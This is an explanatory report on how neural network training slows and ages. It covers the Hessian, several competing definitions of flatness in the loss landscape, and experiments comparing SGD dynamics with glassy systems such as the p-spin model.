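# Stages of neural network training and the role of flat directions in the loss landscape

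## Training as movement over a loss landscape

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training is the search for weights that make the function do a job, such as telling handwritten digits apart or predicting the next word of a text. This search is usually pictured as a walk downhill over a landscape, where each place is a possible setting of the weights and its height is the network's error. The error tends to drop fast at first and then decrease slowly. Several research groups have described training as a series of distinct stages. One explanation for the slow part, from physicists who study glasses, is that the landscape flattens in more and more directions as training continues.

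### Weights, loss and the training step

For each training example, a loss function turns the gap between the network's output and the right answer into a number. The training loss is the average over all n examples:

L(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_w(x_i), y_i)

Here w is all the weights together, f_w(x_i) is the output on example i, y_i is the right answer, and ℓ might be the squared difference between the two. The loss landscape is L viewed as a surface over all possible w. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2027) compares L to the energy of a physical system and the weights to its microscopic parts, but notes that the comparison is loose because the surface depends on the data.

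The gradient g is the list of slopes of L, one per weight. Gradient descent takes a small step against it, w ← w − ηg, where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Computing g over the whole training set is slow, so most training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates g from a small random batch of examples. With 60,000 images and batches of 128, one pass through the data makes about 470 steps, each with a different small error. These random errors keep the weights jittering even where the average slope is close to zero.

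A network can do well on its training examples and badly on others. To check for this, researchers hold some examples back from training and compute the loss on them, called the test loss. In this report, "landscape" always refers to the training loss, because that is the loss the training steps reduce.

### Steep and flat directions

Take a network with only two weights, x and y, and the loss

L = ½(10x² + 0.001y²)

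The lowest point is at x = y = 0. A step of 0.1 from there along x raises the loss by ½ × 10 × 0.01 = 0.05. The same step along y raises it by 0.000005, ten thousand times less. So y is a flat direction, meaning that the weight can move along it while the loss hardly changes.

The numbers 10 and 0.001 are curvatures, the rates at which the slope changes along each direction. The Hessian is the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss, with a row and a column for each weight. In this example it has 10 and 0.001 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In a real network the other entries are not zero, because the effect of changing one weight depends on the rest. But there is always a set of perpendicular directions, the eigenvectors, along which the Hessian is diagonal, and the curvature along each one is its eigenvalue. An eigenvector usually mixes many weights, so a flat direction is usually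 a combination of weight changes whose effects cancel, and rarely a single useless weight.

The y direction, with an eigenvalue of 0.001, counts as flat under a threshold of 0.01 but not under one of 0.0001, so a count of flat directions means little without its threshold. A direction can also have low curvature and still have a large slope. At y = 1,000 the slope along y is 1, so a step of 0.1 towards the minimum lowers the loss by about 0.1, although the eigenvalue is still 0.001. Away from a minimum, some eigenvalues can be strongly negative, which means the surface bends downwards in those directions. These eigenvalues are below any positive threshold, but the directions are not flat in any useful sense.

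Gradient descent moves along the two directions at very different speeds. Each step multiplies x by 1 − 10η and y by 1 − 0.001η. If both start at 1 and η = 0.1, a single step takes x to zero and the loss from about 5 to about 0.0005, but y then needs some 6,900 steps to halve. Raising the learning rate barely helps, because above η = 0.2, which is 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue, x overshoots further with every step and training diverges. Real networks trained at a constant learning rate often end up near their own version of this limit, a regime known as the edge of stability, as *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) illustrates.

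### Three things that papers call flatness

In *On the geometry of flat minima*, Josz (2025) reviews the definitions of flatness in use and concludes that none is commonly agreed on. Three of them are relevant to training stages.

One measure of flatness is the number of near-zero Hessian eigenvalues. *Improving Convergence and Generalization Using Parameter Symmetries* (2023) uses a version of this measure that counts the eigenvalues above a threshold, so a point with fewer of them is flatter. The claim that flat directions accumulate means that the number of near-zero eigenvalues grows.

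Flatness can also mean that the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, is small. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, expand the loss to second order around a minimum. In that approximation, the greatest rise within a distance r is ½λr², where λ is the sharpness. In the two-weight example with r = 0.1, the greatest rise is 0.05, from a step along x. Sharpness is also practical to estimate. The Hessian of a network with a million weights has a trillion entries, but an iterative method can estimate its largest eigenvalue without forming the full matrix.

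The last is volume, the amount of weight space around a solution where the loss is within some tolerance ε of the solution's loss. For a bowl with curvatures a and b, that region is an ellipse of area 2πε/√(ab), so small curvatures affect the volume as much as large ones. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) derives the same dependence from information theory. Its flatness term is a log-determinant, the sum of the logarithms of all the eigenvalues, so the largest eigenvalue alone does not determine it.

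A few made-up bowls show how easily the measures come apart.

| Curvatures | Flat directions (eigenvalue below 0.01) | Largest eigenvalue | Area with loss below 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0.001 | 1 | 10 | 0.31 |
| 40 and 0.001 | 1 | 40 | 0.16 |
| 40 and 0.00001 | 1 | 40 | 1.57 |
| 1 and 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |

A bowl with curvatures 40 and 0.00001 has four times the sharpness and five times the low-loss area of a bowl with curvatures 10 and 0.001, but the same number of flat directions. A bowl with curvatures 1 and 0.1 has the lowest sharpness of the three, the smallest low-loss area, and no flat direction.

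*Low-Pass Filtering SGD for Recovering Flat Optima* (2022) reports a larger version of this exercise, with artificial 100-dimensional Hessians. In one experiment, the share of eigenvalues below 0.001 rose from none to all, and in another, the mean eigenvalue fell from 100 to 1. Of the measures tested, one called effective dimension was the most sensitive to the growing share of tiny eigenvalues but poor at detecting the fall in the mean.

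Measures of flatness can also give conflicting results in real training. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer (the network design behind today's language models) to solve regression problems from examples in its input. They tracked curvature, using the trace and largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, and the local learning coefficient (LLC), which describes how quickly the low-loss volume shrinks as the tolerance tightens. A lower LLC means more degeneracy, or more freedom to change the weights without changing the loss. For part of the run, curvature and LLC rose together. From about step 20,000, curvature fell while the LLC kept rising, so the network became flatter by one measure and less flat by the other. Later both fell, until curvature began rising again at around step 120,000. This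 is only one small model, but it is enough to show that the measures are not interchangeable. Neither rising sharpness nor shrinking volume is enough to show that flat directions are disappearing.

Josz points out that the volume of a low-loss region can be infinite, even for the loss (x₁x₂ − 1)². This is the loss of almost the simplest possible neural network, which multiplies two weights together and has a target of 1. The low-loss region is a strip along the curve x₁x₂ = 1. As x₁ grows, the strip narrows in proportion to 1/x₁, which is too slow for the total area to be finite. Researchers therefore need a way to keep the volume finite. Hoogland and colleagues define the LLC inside a ball around the solution, while Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, weight each point by how likely it was as a random starting point.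 Scherlis and Belrose also require the network's outputs, not just its loss, to stay nearly the same. By that measure, the volume around Pythia 31M, a small language model, shrank over the course of training.

The loss landscape around a trained network also varies with distance from it. In experiments on synthetic data and handwritten digits, *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks* (2026) found that the low-loss volume around the trained network shrank when examples with different labels were more thoroughly mixed together. It shrank most over an inner range of distances, a pattern that a single local number would not capture.

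### Why surplus weights leave flat directions

The loss (x₁x₂ − 1)² also shows where many flat directions come from. The two weights only have to satisfy one equation, x₁x₂ = 1, so the solutions form a curve along which the loss stays at zero.

Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved the general version. Suppose the loss is a sum of squared errors, L = Σ f_i², with one error f_i for each of d training examples, and the network has n weights, where n > d. At zero loss, every f_i is zero. Close to such a point, f_i² grows only along the gradient of f_i, so each example adds one curved direction. Any direction perpendicular to all d gradients is flat. The Hessian therefore has d positive eigenvalues and n − d that are exactly zero, and the zero-loss weights form a smooth surface of dimension n − d. The theorem assumes that the activation functions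 (the nonlinear functions applied inside the network) are smooth and that a zero-loss point exists, which Cooper proved for sufficiently wide networks of one common type. It may also require an arbitrarily small change to the data.

When each example has several outputs, each output is a separate constraint. A network with a million weights, trained to zero loss on 10,000 images with ten outputs each, has 100,000 constraints and therefore 900,000 flat directions.

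A network is over-parametrised if it has enough weights to fit its training data almost exactly, and under-parametrised if it has too few. Huang and Deng call the size at which networks become over-parametrised the interpolation threshold. Below it, no setting of the weights reaches zero training loss because the constraints conflict, while above it the solutions typically form a large connected region.

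Symmetry also creates flat directions, which counting constraints does not explain. In a network built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass positive inputs through unchanged and output zero for negative ones, doubling the weights going into a unit and halving those coming out doesn't change what the network computes. This gives a flat direction however much data there is.

Arjevani (2026) finds in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* that the large cluster of near-zero eigenvalues persists even when training examples far outnumber weights, a case the counting argument does not explain. Arjevani attributes the cluster to symmetries of the Hessian that hold exactly at a nearby idealised configuration and approximately at the real one. The analysis also covers untrained networks. In a three-layer network with random starting weights, nearly all the eigenvalues are close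 to zero once the hidden layers are wide enough.

A mostly flat Hessian in a trained network is weak evidence that flat directions build up during training. Cooper's theorem describes the end of training, at zero loss, and does not give the number of flat directions at earlier points. Arjevani's result suggests that in wide networks most directions may be flat before the first step. To test for a buildup, a researcher needs to count flat directions at several points in the same run, using the same threshold each time.

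### What counts as a stage

Researchers define stages of training by measuring some quantity over time and dividing the run where that quantity's behaviour changes. *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* (2025) uses a definition from physics, in which a phase is a region where properties stay uniform or vary smoothly, and a transition is an abrupt change in them. Some apparent transitions, according to the paper, may come from the way people measure.

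Different measurements divide the same run differently. In the regression transformer, Hoogland and colleagues placed stage boundaries at plateaus of the LLC, but the Hessian statistics showed only one of the four boundaries. To find the plateaus, they smoothed the LLC curve, took its slope against the logarithm of training time, and looked for points where the slope was nearly zero. They acknowledge that the result depends on the amount of smoothing, the spacing of the saved checkpoints, how close to zero the slope must be, and the use of logarithmic time. With those choices fixed, repeat runs of the regression model gave consistent stages. For a small language model, the early stages recurred in all five runs, but the last stage split further in three of them.

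The training loss can hide abrupt changes in a model. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tracked a model's generated text over five runs. The average length of correctly spelled words jumped from about 1.5 to about 2.5 characters, and several other statistics shifted in the same period, while the training and test losses declined smoothly. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) attributes such smooth curves to averaging over examples that improve suddenly at different times. Splitting the loss by example and by direction of movement in weight space reveals these sudden improvements.

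It is just as easy to mistake a gradual change for a sudden one. Suppose a model's accuracy on single characters climbs steadily from 80% to 98%. If errors are independent, its chance of getting a ten-character word entirely right rises from 11% to 82%, which looks like a sudden jump on a graph. Counts of flat directions can mislead in the same way. If thousands of eigenvalues decrease gradually and fall below 0.01 at about the same time, the count jumps even though the loss surface hasn't changed abruptly.

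### Do flat directions accumulate, and do they slow training?

The explanation from glass physics dates from *Comparing Dynamics* (2018), which suggests both that the number of flat directions keeps growing during a training run and that this growth causes training to slow down.

The number of flat directions might rise while the slowdown comes from something else, such as a learning rate held down by a few very steep directions. A slowdown alone also doesn't show that the number of flat directions has grown. In the two-weight bowl, the Hessian never changes, yet training is fast for one step and then slow for thousands, because it reaches the minimum along the steep direction almost at once and then has only the flat direction left.

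## The 2018 experiments that linked slow training to flat directions

Marco Baity-Jesi and eight colleagues presented *Comparing Dynamics* at a machine-learning conference in 2018. They trained several image classifiers, recorded how far the weights moved at different points in each run, and compared the results with a standard model of a glass. A revised version, published in a physics journal in 2019, kept the claim that a growing number of flat directions slows training.

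### Why compare a network with a glass

A glass forms when a liquid cools too fast to crystallise. The molecules stay disordered and rearrange more and more slowly, without reaching the lowest-energy state. Physicists study this with a quench, a sudden drop in temperature from a hot, random starting state. Training also starts from a random state and moves downhill on the loss landscape with some noise.

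After a quench, however, a glassy system spends long periods in local minima, where every small move raises the energy even though far lower places exist elsewhere, but networks routinely fit their training data perfectly. Some researchers at the time thought this was because training avoided the many poor minima in the loss landscape and reached good ones. Others thought that a large enough network had no poor minima. Exact calculations for realistic networks were too hard, so the team tried to infer the landscape's shape from how the weights moved through it.

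Much of the argument is about barriers, which are stretches of higher loss between the current weights and better ones. The gradient only pulls the weights downhill, so they need a chance run of noise to cross a barrier, and the typical wait grows exponentially with the barrier's height. If training had to cross barriers, these waits alone could explain why it slows down.

### Four networks at a constant learning rate

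The team reported four main experiments.

| Network | Weights | Images | Batch size | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model, one hidden layer of 10,000 units | about 30 million | CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Fully connected, layers of 100, 100 and 10 units | about 90,000 | MNIST | 128 | 0.01 |
| Small convolutional network | about 60,000 | CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0.01 |
| ResNet18 | about 20 million | CIFAR-100 | 64 | 0.01 |

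MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small colour photographs sorted into 10 and 100 classes. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across an image. ResNet18 is a deeper convolutional network with shortcuts that carry signals past some of its layers.

*Comparing Dynamics* gives 3 × 10⁸ weights for the toy model, which looks like an error. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so 10,000 hidden units need about 3 × 10⁷ weights, and elsewhere the paper gives a range of 10⁴ to 10⁷ weights for its networks. The toy model matters because its design follows a 2016 study by Freeman and Bruna, who showed that a network of this kind has no barriers if its hidden layer is large enough.

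The learning rate stayed constant throughout each run. Practitioners often lower it during training, which makes the weights change more slowly whatever the shape of the landscape, so keeping it constant ruled out that cause of slowing. Most runs continued long after the network had classified every training image correctly.

The team plotted everything against the logarithm of the number of steps, so steps 10 to 100 take up as much room as steps 10,000 to 100,000. This makes slow changes late in training visible and also stretches out the first few steps.

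### Exploration, descent and diffusion

All four loss curves had roughly the same shape. Up to a time t₁, the loss and accuracy stayed about constant, which the team describes as exploration at high loss. The loss then began to fall roughly linearly in log t. At a later time t₂, the training loss came close to zero and began to decrease much more slowly. The transitions between these stages were less distinct in the toy model, so t₁ and t₂ are harder to place on its curve.

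A loss that falls linearly in log t can be written as L ≈ a − b log t, so its rate of change is proportional to 1/t. Going from step 1,000 to step 10,000 lowers the loss by as much as going from step 100 to step 1,000, but takes ten times as many steps. The team set out to explain this slowdown.

To see what the weights were doing meanwhile, the team used the mean-square displacement

Δ(t_w, t_w + t) = (1/M) Σ (w_i(t_w) − w_i(t_w + t))²

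where M is the number of weights. The waiting time t_w is how long training has already run when the measurement begins, and t is how much longer it runs before the second snapshot. If the movement has become stationary, Δ depends only on t. A system that is ageing needs a longer t to cover the same distance when t_w is larger.

In the small convolutional network, the curves for waiting times below t₁ coincided. For waiting times between t₁ and t₂, the weights took longer to move the later the measurement began, so the network was ageing. Each of these curves flattened abruptly once the run passed t₂, when the weights almost stopped moving. For waiting times beyond t₂, the characteristic time no longer grew.

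These curves need a correction because the noise in SGD changes during training, unlike the thermal noise in a glass held at a fixed temperature. A common classification loss is −log q, where q is the probability the network gives to the right answer. For each example, the gradient of this loss with respect to the right answer's score has size 1 − q. As q goes from 0.5 to 0.99, the gradient becomes 50 times smaller and its square 2,500 times smaller. Well-fitted examples therefore add very little noise, so late in training the weights would jitter less even if the landscape had the same shape everywhere.

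The team measured the noise as the variance of the gradient across training examples,

D = average over examples s of (1/M) |∇L_s − ∇L|²

where ∇L_s is the gradient for one example and ∇L the gradient for the whole training set. A batch of B examples averages out part of this noise and leaves a variance of about D/B per weight. If the weights felt no slope at all, each step would add about η²D/B to Δ, so dividing Δ by D should put early and late measurements on the same scale.

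After this correction, the curves for waiting times below t₂ still differed from one another, while those for later waiting times collapsed onto a single curve. For moderate t, the later curves rose in proportion to t, as they would for a diffusing particle, which is moved only by random kicks. The team concluded that after t₂ the weights diffuse at or near the bottom of the landscape.

The result is less clean for larger networks. ResNet18 did not train long enough to fully enter the diffusive regime, and its late curves show a mixture of behaviours. In further experiments, the curves for LeNet, a small convolutional network, collapsed at least as well as those for the small network in the table. The curves for deeper and wider ResNets collapsed less well, but they had the slope expected from diffusion. The team suspected that the cause was the noise correction, which uses the value of D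 at the start of each measurement and ignores later changes. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. The number of repeats was also small. The team averaged over eight random starts for the fully connected network and two for ResNet18, and did not average for the other two networks.

### How the p-spin glass slows down

For comparison, the team used the p-spin model with p = 3, a simplified glass that physicists can analyse almost completely. Its state is a list of N numbers σ_i whose squares add up to N, so it is a point on a sphere in N dimensions. The energy is

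E = −Σ J_ijk σ_i σ_j σ_k

summed over all triples, with random couplings J_ijk. Some couplings favour a positive product and others a negative one, and no state satisfies them all. The team simulated a quench from infinite temperature to 0.5, below the temperature of about 0.61 where the model's dynamics become glassy. The energy then falls as a power of time, and the model ages.

On the timescales that a simulation of a large system can reach, the slowness comes from the geometry of the space of states rather than from barriers, as Kurchan and Laloux explained in *Phase space geometry and slow dynamics*. They divide the space into basins, each containing all the points from which gradient descent leads to the same minimum. In many dimensions, nearly all of a region's volume lies close to its border. In a ball with 1,000 dimensions, for example, the outer 1% of the radius contains 99.996%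 of the volume. A random starting point is therefore almost certain to be near the border of its basin. A point exactly on the border would never reach a minimum, because it would move along the border to a saddle, where the slope is zero but the surface still bends downwards in at least one direction. A point near the border follows a similar path and takes a long time to get away.

This affects the eigenvalues of the Hessian. Most are positive and settle quickly, while a tail of negative ones shrinks slowly towards zero. The negative eigenvalues correspond to directions in which the system can still move downhill, so as they become fewer and smaller in magnitude, the energy falls more slowly. The energy approaches a threshold, the level of the highest and widest minima. Getting much lower would take exponentially long, so the system never reaches the deepest minima. This picture does not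 hold even for all glasses, since *Rethinking mean-field glassy dynamics and its relation with the energy landscape* (2019) found that in a mixed version of the model the final energy can depend on the starting condition.

*Comparing Dynamics* describes the slowing of the p-spin model as the emergence of almost flat directions. This is true of the directions in which the system is still moving, but nearly flat directions become rarer overall as the model slows down. According to Kurchan and Laloux, the eigenvalues of the three-spin model fill a semicircle about 6.9 wide, which moves upwards without changing shape as the energy falls. They checked this in a simulation with 200 spins. By their formula, when the energy per spin is 0.1 above the threshold, about 1.5% of the eigenvalues are negative and about 1.5% are within 0.1 of zero on either side. At the threshold, none are negative and only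 0.3% are within 0.1 of zero. The model slows because it has lost its steep ways down and has only almost flat ones left. If neural networks really accumulate flat directions, they differ from the p-spin model in this respect.

### The network with ten hidden neurons

Unlike the glass, the networks in the main experiments reached almost the lowest possible loss and stopped ageing once they got there. Their displacement curves also lacked a pattern seen in the p-spin model, where curves for different waiting times coincide at first, then level off for a while before rising again. The height of this plateau indicates how tightly the system is confined before it drifts away. Kerr Winter and Janssen later found ageing without such confinement in other networks (*Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, 2024).

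The team suspected that the difference came from having so many weights. Extra variables can open a way around an obstacle, and physicists had recently shown that adding them to simulated glasses speeds the glasses up greatly. To test the idea, the team cut the toy model's hidden layer from 10,000 units to 10 and trained it on CIFAR-10 with the same batch size and learning rate.

| | Main networks | Three-spin glass | Ten-neuron network |
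|---|---|---|---|
| Final loss or energy | Close to the lowest possible | Well above the lowest possible | Levels off above zero |
| Displacement curves at short times | Depend on waiting time during the descent | Coincide | Coincide |
| Late behaviour | Ageing stops, diffusion begins | Ageing continues | Ageing, as in a glass |

The small network behaved like a glass, which led the team to conjecture that training has two phases with a transition between them. In the easy phase, over-parametrised networks move along a huge number of flat directions and learn well. In the hard phase, under-parametrised networks get trapped in a rough landscape. The team compared the transition to jamming, the point at which a packing of loose grains becomes rigid, where many flat directions also appear or disappear.

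The control changes more than the number of weights. With ten hidden units, the network has about 31,000 weights. The small convolutional network has only about twice as many, yet it reached almost zero loss on the same images. The ten-neuron network also passes 3,072 inputs through only ten hidden units, and that bottleneck may matter as much as the weight count. The published comparison includes no sizes between 10,000 and ten hidden units, so it can't show whether there is a sharp transition in that range.

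Both the large networks and the small one show ageing. The team attributes it to flat directions in the large networks and to trapping in the small one, so the cause can't be identified from ageing alone. The short-time behaviour of the curves is a better indicator of trapping.

### The argument for flat directions

The team argued for flat directions by elimination, with support from earlier studies, and did not compute a Hessian. Training slows down and ages, but barriers seem an unlikely cause. A large network that had to cross high barriers would need exponentially long to reach the bottom of the landscape, and these networks reached it. The toy model also ages, although a network of its kind should have no barriers if it is wide enough. Something else must be slowing training, and flat directions slow the p-spin model even without barrier crossing. The paper also cites eigenvalue measurements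 by LeCun and colleagues and by Sagun and colleagues, who had found many flat directions in other networks.

The paper links slow training to flat directions more firmly as it goes on. In the abstract, the findings "suggest" that flat directions slow training. After the loss curves, the slowdown is "likely related" to flat directions, and in the discussion it "can be instead traced back to" them. The displacement measurements appear between those last two statements, but neither they nor the loss curves count flat directions.

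The step that rules out barriers is fairly convincing. Its one weakness is that the toy model only resembles the networks in the theorem. The paper says the model "supposedly" has no barriers, and the team didn't check whether 10,000 units are enough. But all the large networks came close to zero loss, which is also evidence against barriers and doesn't depend on the theorem.

The next step is weak because the slowdown could have causes other than barriers or a growing number of flat directions, and physicists already knew of some. *Out of equilibrium dynamics in spin-glasses and other glassy systems* describes a model whose aging is attributed to "entropic barriers". Nothing blocks the way down, but downhill moves become so rare that the system takes ever longer to find one. After the system has run for a time t_w, the decaying part of its correlation falls over a further time t as t_w/(t_w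 + t), so it takes another t_w to halve. The energies of the states are independent of one another, so the model has no smooth surface that could become flatter.

There is some reason to expect real flattening in these networks. The fully connected and small convolutional networks used the logarithmic loss described above, whose curvature with respect to the right answer's score is q(1 − q). This falls from 0.25 at q = 0.5 to about 0.01 at q = 0.99. As the network becomes confident, changes in its scores affect the loss less, which pushes the Hessian's eigenvalues down. The toy model used squared error, but its output passes through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that also goes flat as its output approaches 0 or 1. However, the eigenvalues also depend on how strongly the scores respond to the weights, and if that response grows during training, it can cancel the effect. Only measuring the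 Hessian can show whether its eigenvalues fall overall.

### A fixed bowl that slows down and ages

The earlier two-weight bowl slowed down although its Hessian never changed. A fixed bowl with four directions can reproduce more of the 2018 evidence. As an illustration, take

L = ½(x₁² + 0.1x₂² + 0.01x₃² + 0.001x₄²)

and start with a total loss of 1, shared equally between the directions. With η = 0.1, the distance from the minimum along a direction of curvature λ shrinks by a factor of e in about 1/(ηλ) steps, which gives relaxation times of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps. The table shows the loss at several steps, and how many further steps it takes from there to reach a displacement of Δ = 0.1.

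| Step | Loss | Further steps to reach Δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | about 15 |
| 10 | 0.73 | about 31 |
| 100 | 0.48 | about 72 |
| 1,000 | 0.24 | about 205 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | about 800 |

Between steps 10 and 10,000, the loss falls by 0.20 to 0.25 with every tenfold increase in time, which is close to a straight line in log t. This happens because each direction's quarter of the loss disappears about ten times later than that of the next steeper direction. Training in the bowl also ages: after 10,000 steps, it takes more than 50 times as long to cover the same distance as it did at the start. This slowdown occurs even though the bowl has exactly one curvature below 0.01 throughout.

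Training in a bowl can also look like the exploration regime. If the learning rate is 0.001 instead of 0.1, training takes a hundred times longer, and the loss is still at about 95% of its starting value after 100 steps. On a logarithmic axis, this looks like a long flat stretch before the descent. Displacement curves that start within this stretch nearly coincide because the weights have hardly moved yet. A flat start on a logarithmic plot is therefore weak evidence for a separate regime, although real networks may still explore at first.

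Measuring curvature only along the direction of movement can also mislead. At the start, the gradient in this bowl points mostly along the steepest direction, and the curvature along the gradient is 0.91. By step 1,000, training has converged along the steep directions, so the gradient points along the flatter ones, where the curvature is 0.007. Judged by these measurements alone, the landscape would seem to have become more than a hundred times flatter.

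Glass physicists had found the same thing in more serious models well before 2018. Cugliandolo, Kurchan and Parisi, in *Off equilibrium dynamics and aging in unfrustrated systems*, studied a field with a fixed quadratic energy and a continuous range of curvatures. The field ages forever if the curvatures extend down to zero, but if the smallest curvature is positive, it reaches equilibrium after a finite time and stops ageing. The four-direction bowl is a crude version of the second case. With a little constant noise, it would stop ageing after a few tens of thousands of steps, much as the trained networks did after t₂.

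The p-spin model with p = 2, which Kurchan and Laloux also analysed, is another example. Its energy is a quadratic function on a sphere, with only two minima. The eigenvectors of its Hessian never change, and the eigenvalues all shift upwards together over time. The model still ages, and the number of negative eigenvalues falls in proportion to t^(−3/2), which is a thousandfold drop between times 100 and 10,000.

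The bowl is not a realistic model of a network. Its loss curve is so straight because the loss is split into equal shares, and real Hessians change during training. But a fixed landscape with a wide spread of curvatures should still produce a loss that falls linearly in log t, with ageing and no barriers. These measurements can't distinguish such a landscape from one that gains flat directions during training.

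### What diffusion reveals about flatness

The late, diffusive movement is better evidence, because a weight can only wander far in a direction where nothing pulls it back. Consider a single direction with curvature λ, and let the gradient contain random noise ξ with variance 1:

x ← x − η(λx + ξ)

With η = 0.1, each step adds η² = 0.01 to the variance of x. If the direction is exactly flat, nothing removes this variance, and after 1,000 steps the mean-square displacement Δ is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. If the curvature is 1, each step also multiplies x by 0.9, so the variance settles at 0.01/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.053. Snapshots taken far apart are then almost independent, so Δ levels off at twice the variance, about 0.105. After 1,000 steps, Δ is nearly a hundred times as large in the flat direction, and the gap keeps growing.

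A displacement that keeps rising in proportion to t is therefore a sign that at least some directions are very flat. The longer the rise lasts, the flatter they must be. With a curvature of 0.001, Δ reaches 9.5 after 1,000 steps, compared with 10 for a perfectly flat direction, although it eventually levels off at 100. In general, a direction looks flat for t steps if its curvature is well below 1/(ηt). When the late curves in *Comparing Dynamics* rise in a straight line, they put an upper limit on the curvature of the directions that dominate the movement.

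The experiments don't show how many directions are flat, because Δ is an average over all the weights. If a tenth of the directions are flat and the rest have a curvature of 1, Δ is about 1.1 after 1,000 steps, nearly all of it from the flat tenth, and it keeps rising linearly. The slope would give the share of flat directions if the noise were equally strong in all of them, but according to the paper, diffusion may be faster in some directions than in others. A few flat directions with strong noise can produce the same slope as many with weak noise.

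The other limitation is timing. The claim is about the descent between t₁ and t₂, but diffusion appears after t₂, when the loss is already close to zero. A network that had all its flat directions before training began would diffuse in the same way once its steep directions had relaxed.

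## Later experiments on ageing and perturbation in other networks

*Comparing Dynamics* attributes ageing in large networks to flat directions and ageing in a small network to trapping. Other researchers have since looked for ageing in networks with very few minima, under steadier noise, and in models other than image classifiers. Some have also slightly changed the weights partway through training to see whether the run returns to its original trajectory.

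### Ageing in networks with few minima

If having many local minima caused ageing, a network with fewer minima should age less. Herrera Segura, Montoya and Tapias (2022), in *Subaging in underparametrized Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks so small that earlier researchers had catalogued many of their minima. Each had about 70 weights and learned from 1,000 examples to predict which of four stable arrangements a group of three atoms would settle into. The catalogue listed about 10 minima for the network with one hidden layer, 1,000 for two layers, and 10,000 for three.

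All three networks trained by SGD at a constant learning rate for 150,000 steps. After about 1,000 steps, the loss reached the level of the lowest minima, learning slowed, and all three networks began to age. To compare them, Herrera Segura and colleagues recorded how many steps the weights needed to reach a displacement of Δ = 0.01 from each waiting time. This number eventually grew with waiting time at about the same rate in all three networks, despite the thousandfold difference in the number of minima.

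They then trained a chain of three hidden layers with one neuron each. A day-long, non-exhaustive search found only one pair of minima. The chain still slowed down and aged in much the same way, so ageing doesn't seem to require a landscape full of traps.

In networks trained on MNIST with three hidden layers of 7 to 17 neurons, the time the weights took to cover a fixed displacement grew as t_w^0.709, where t_w is the waiting time. Doubling the waiting time therefore made the same displacement take about 1.6 times as long. Physicists call this subageing because the time grows less than proportionally to the waiting time. The exponent was about the same for every width, with 100 networks at each.

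Herrera Segura and colleagues also plotted the Hessian's eigenvalues at several points in training. The eigenvalues were widely spread at the start and mostly close to zero at the end, with fewer negative ones. Evidence from the same kind of run as the displacement curves is rare, and this evidence fits the idea that the landscape flattens. But these networks had too few weights to fit their data, which is the case the 2018 team explained by trapping. The plots show only the spread of the eigenvalues, not how many lie below a fixed threshold.

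### Constant noise instead of batch noise

Batch noise complicates any comparison with a glass because its size and direction change during training. Kerr Winter and Janssen replaced it with Langevin noise, the kind physicists use to model heat. At every step, each weight receives an independent random change whose typical size depends on a fixed temperature. Because this noise does not fade as the network fits its data, fading noise cannot explain a slowdown.

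The experiments used about 10,000 fully connected networks, many of which needed more than 100 hours of processor time. Each network had six hidden layers and between 4,830 and 34,522 weights. The networks were trained to tell even digits from odd ones in 60,000 MNIST images, each compressed to ten numbers. Parts of the analysis were repeated on CIFAR-10, with its ten classes split into two groups of five.

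The loss for each example was ½ max(0, 1 − yf)², where f is the network's output and y is +1 or −1. An example stops adding to the loss once its output is on the correct side of zero by at least 1. The smaller networks ended with a loss of about 10⁻², while the larger ones could reach about 10⁻¹⁰. The transition came at about 0.18 weights per example, or roughly 10,800 weights. Even above that size, some random starts failed to reach zero loss.

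The earlier rule of one weight per constraint, which would suggest a much higher threshold, doesn't apply here because this loss only requires each output to pass a margin, not to hit an exact value. If every output is safely past its margin, a small change to any weight leaves the loss at zero. The zero-loss region is then flat in every direction, not just in the directions left over after fitting the data.

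Kerr Winter and Janssen first trained each network to a low loss with SGD. They then switched to Langevin noise and waited, for 20,000 steps in most measurements. After the wait, they tracked what they call the overlap, the share of weights still within a small distance of where they were when the wait ended.

In the smaller networks, the overlap fell faster at higher temperatures, as it would if random kicks moved the weights. Below a certain temperature, the speed no longer depended on the noise, which suggests that slopes in the landscape were moving the weights instead. The networks aged only below this temperature. They slowed down as the waiting time increased from 20,000 to 150,000 steps, but this range is too narrow to show whether the slowdown follows a power law.

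The larger networks did not age at any temperature. This is consistent with the 2018 result, because they were already on the zero-loss plateau when the measurements began, and the 2018 networks also stopped ageing once they reached the bottom of the landscape. With the noise turned off, the weights of the larger networks hardly moved, with Δ around 10⁻¹⁶ after 100,000 steps. The experiment supports the claim that large networks diffuse over flat regions after training, but it doesn't test whether they age while the loss is still falling.

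### Which glass-like signs survive

In a liquid about to become a glass, displacement curves level off because neighbours hold each particle in a cage until it escapes. Kerr Winter and Janssen found no such caging in their networks. Some curves had a small plateau, but it remained when the noise was turned off, so it did not come from weights being trapped until noise freed them. Unlike in a glass, the relaxation time also did not diverge at any temperature above zero. They suggest that basins in the loss landscape have no typical size and may be much longer in some directions than in others.

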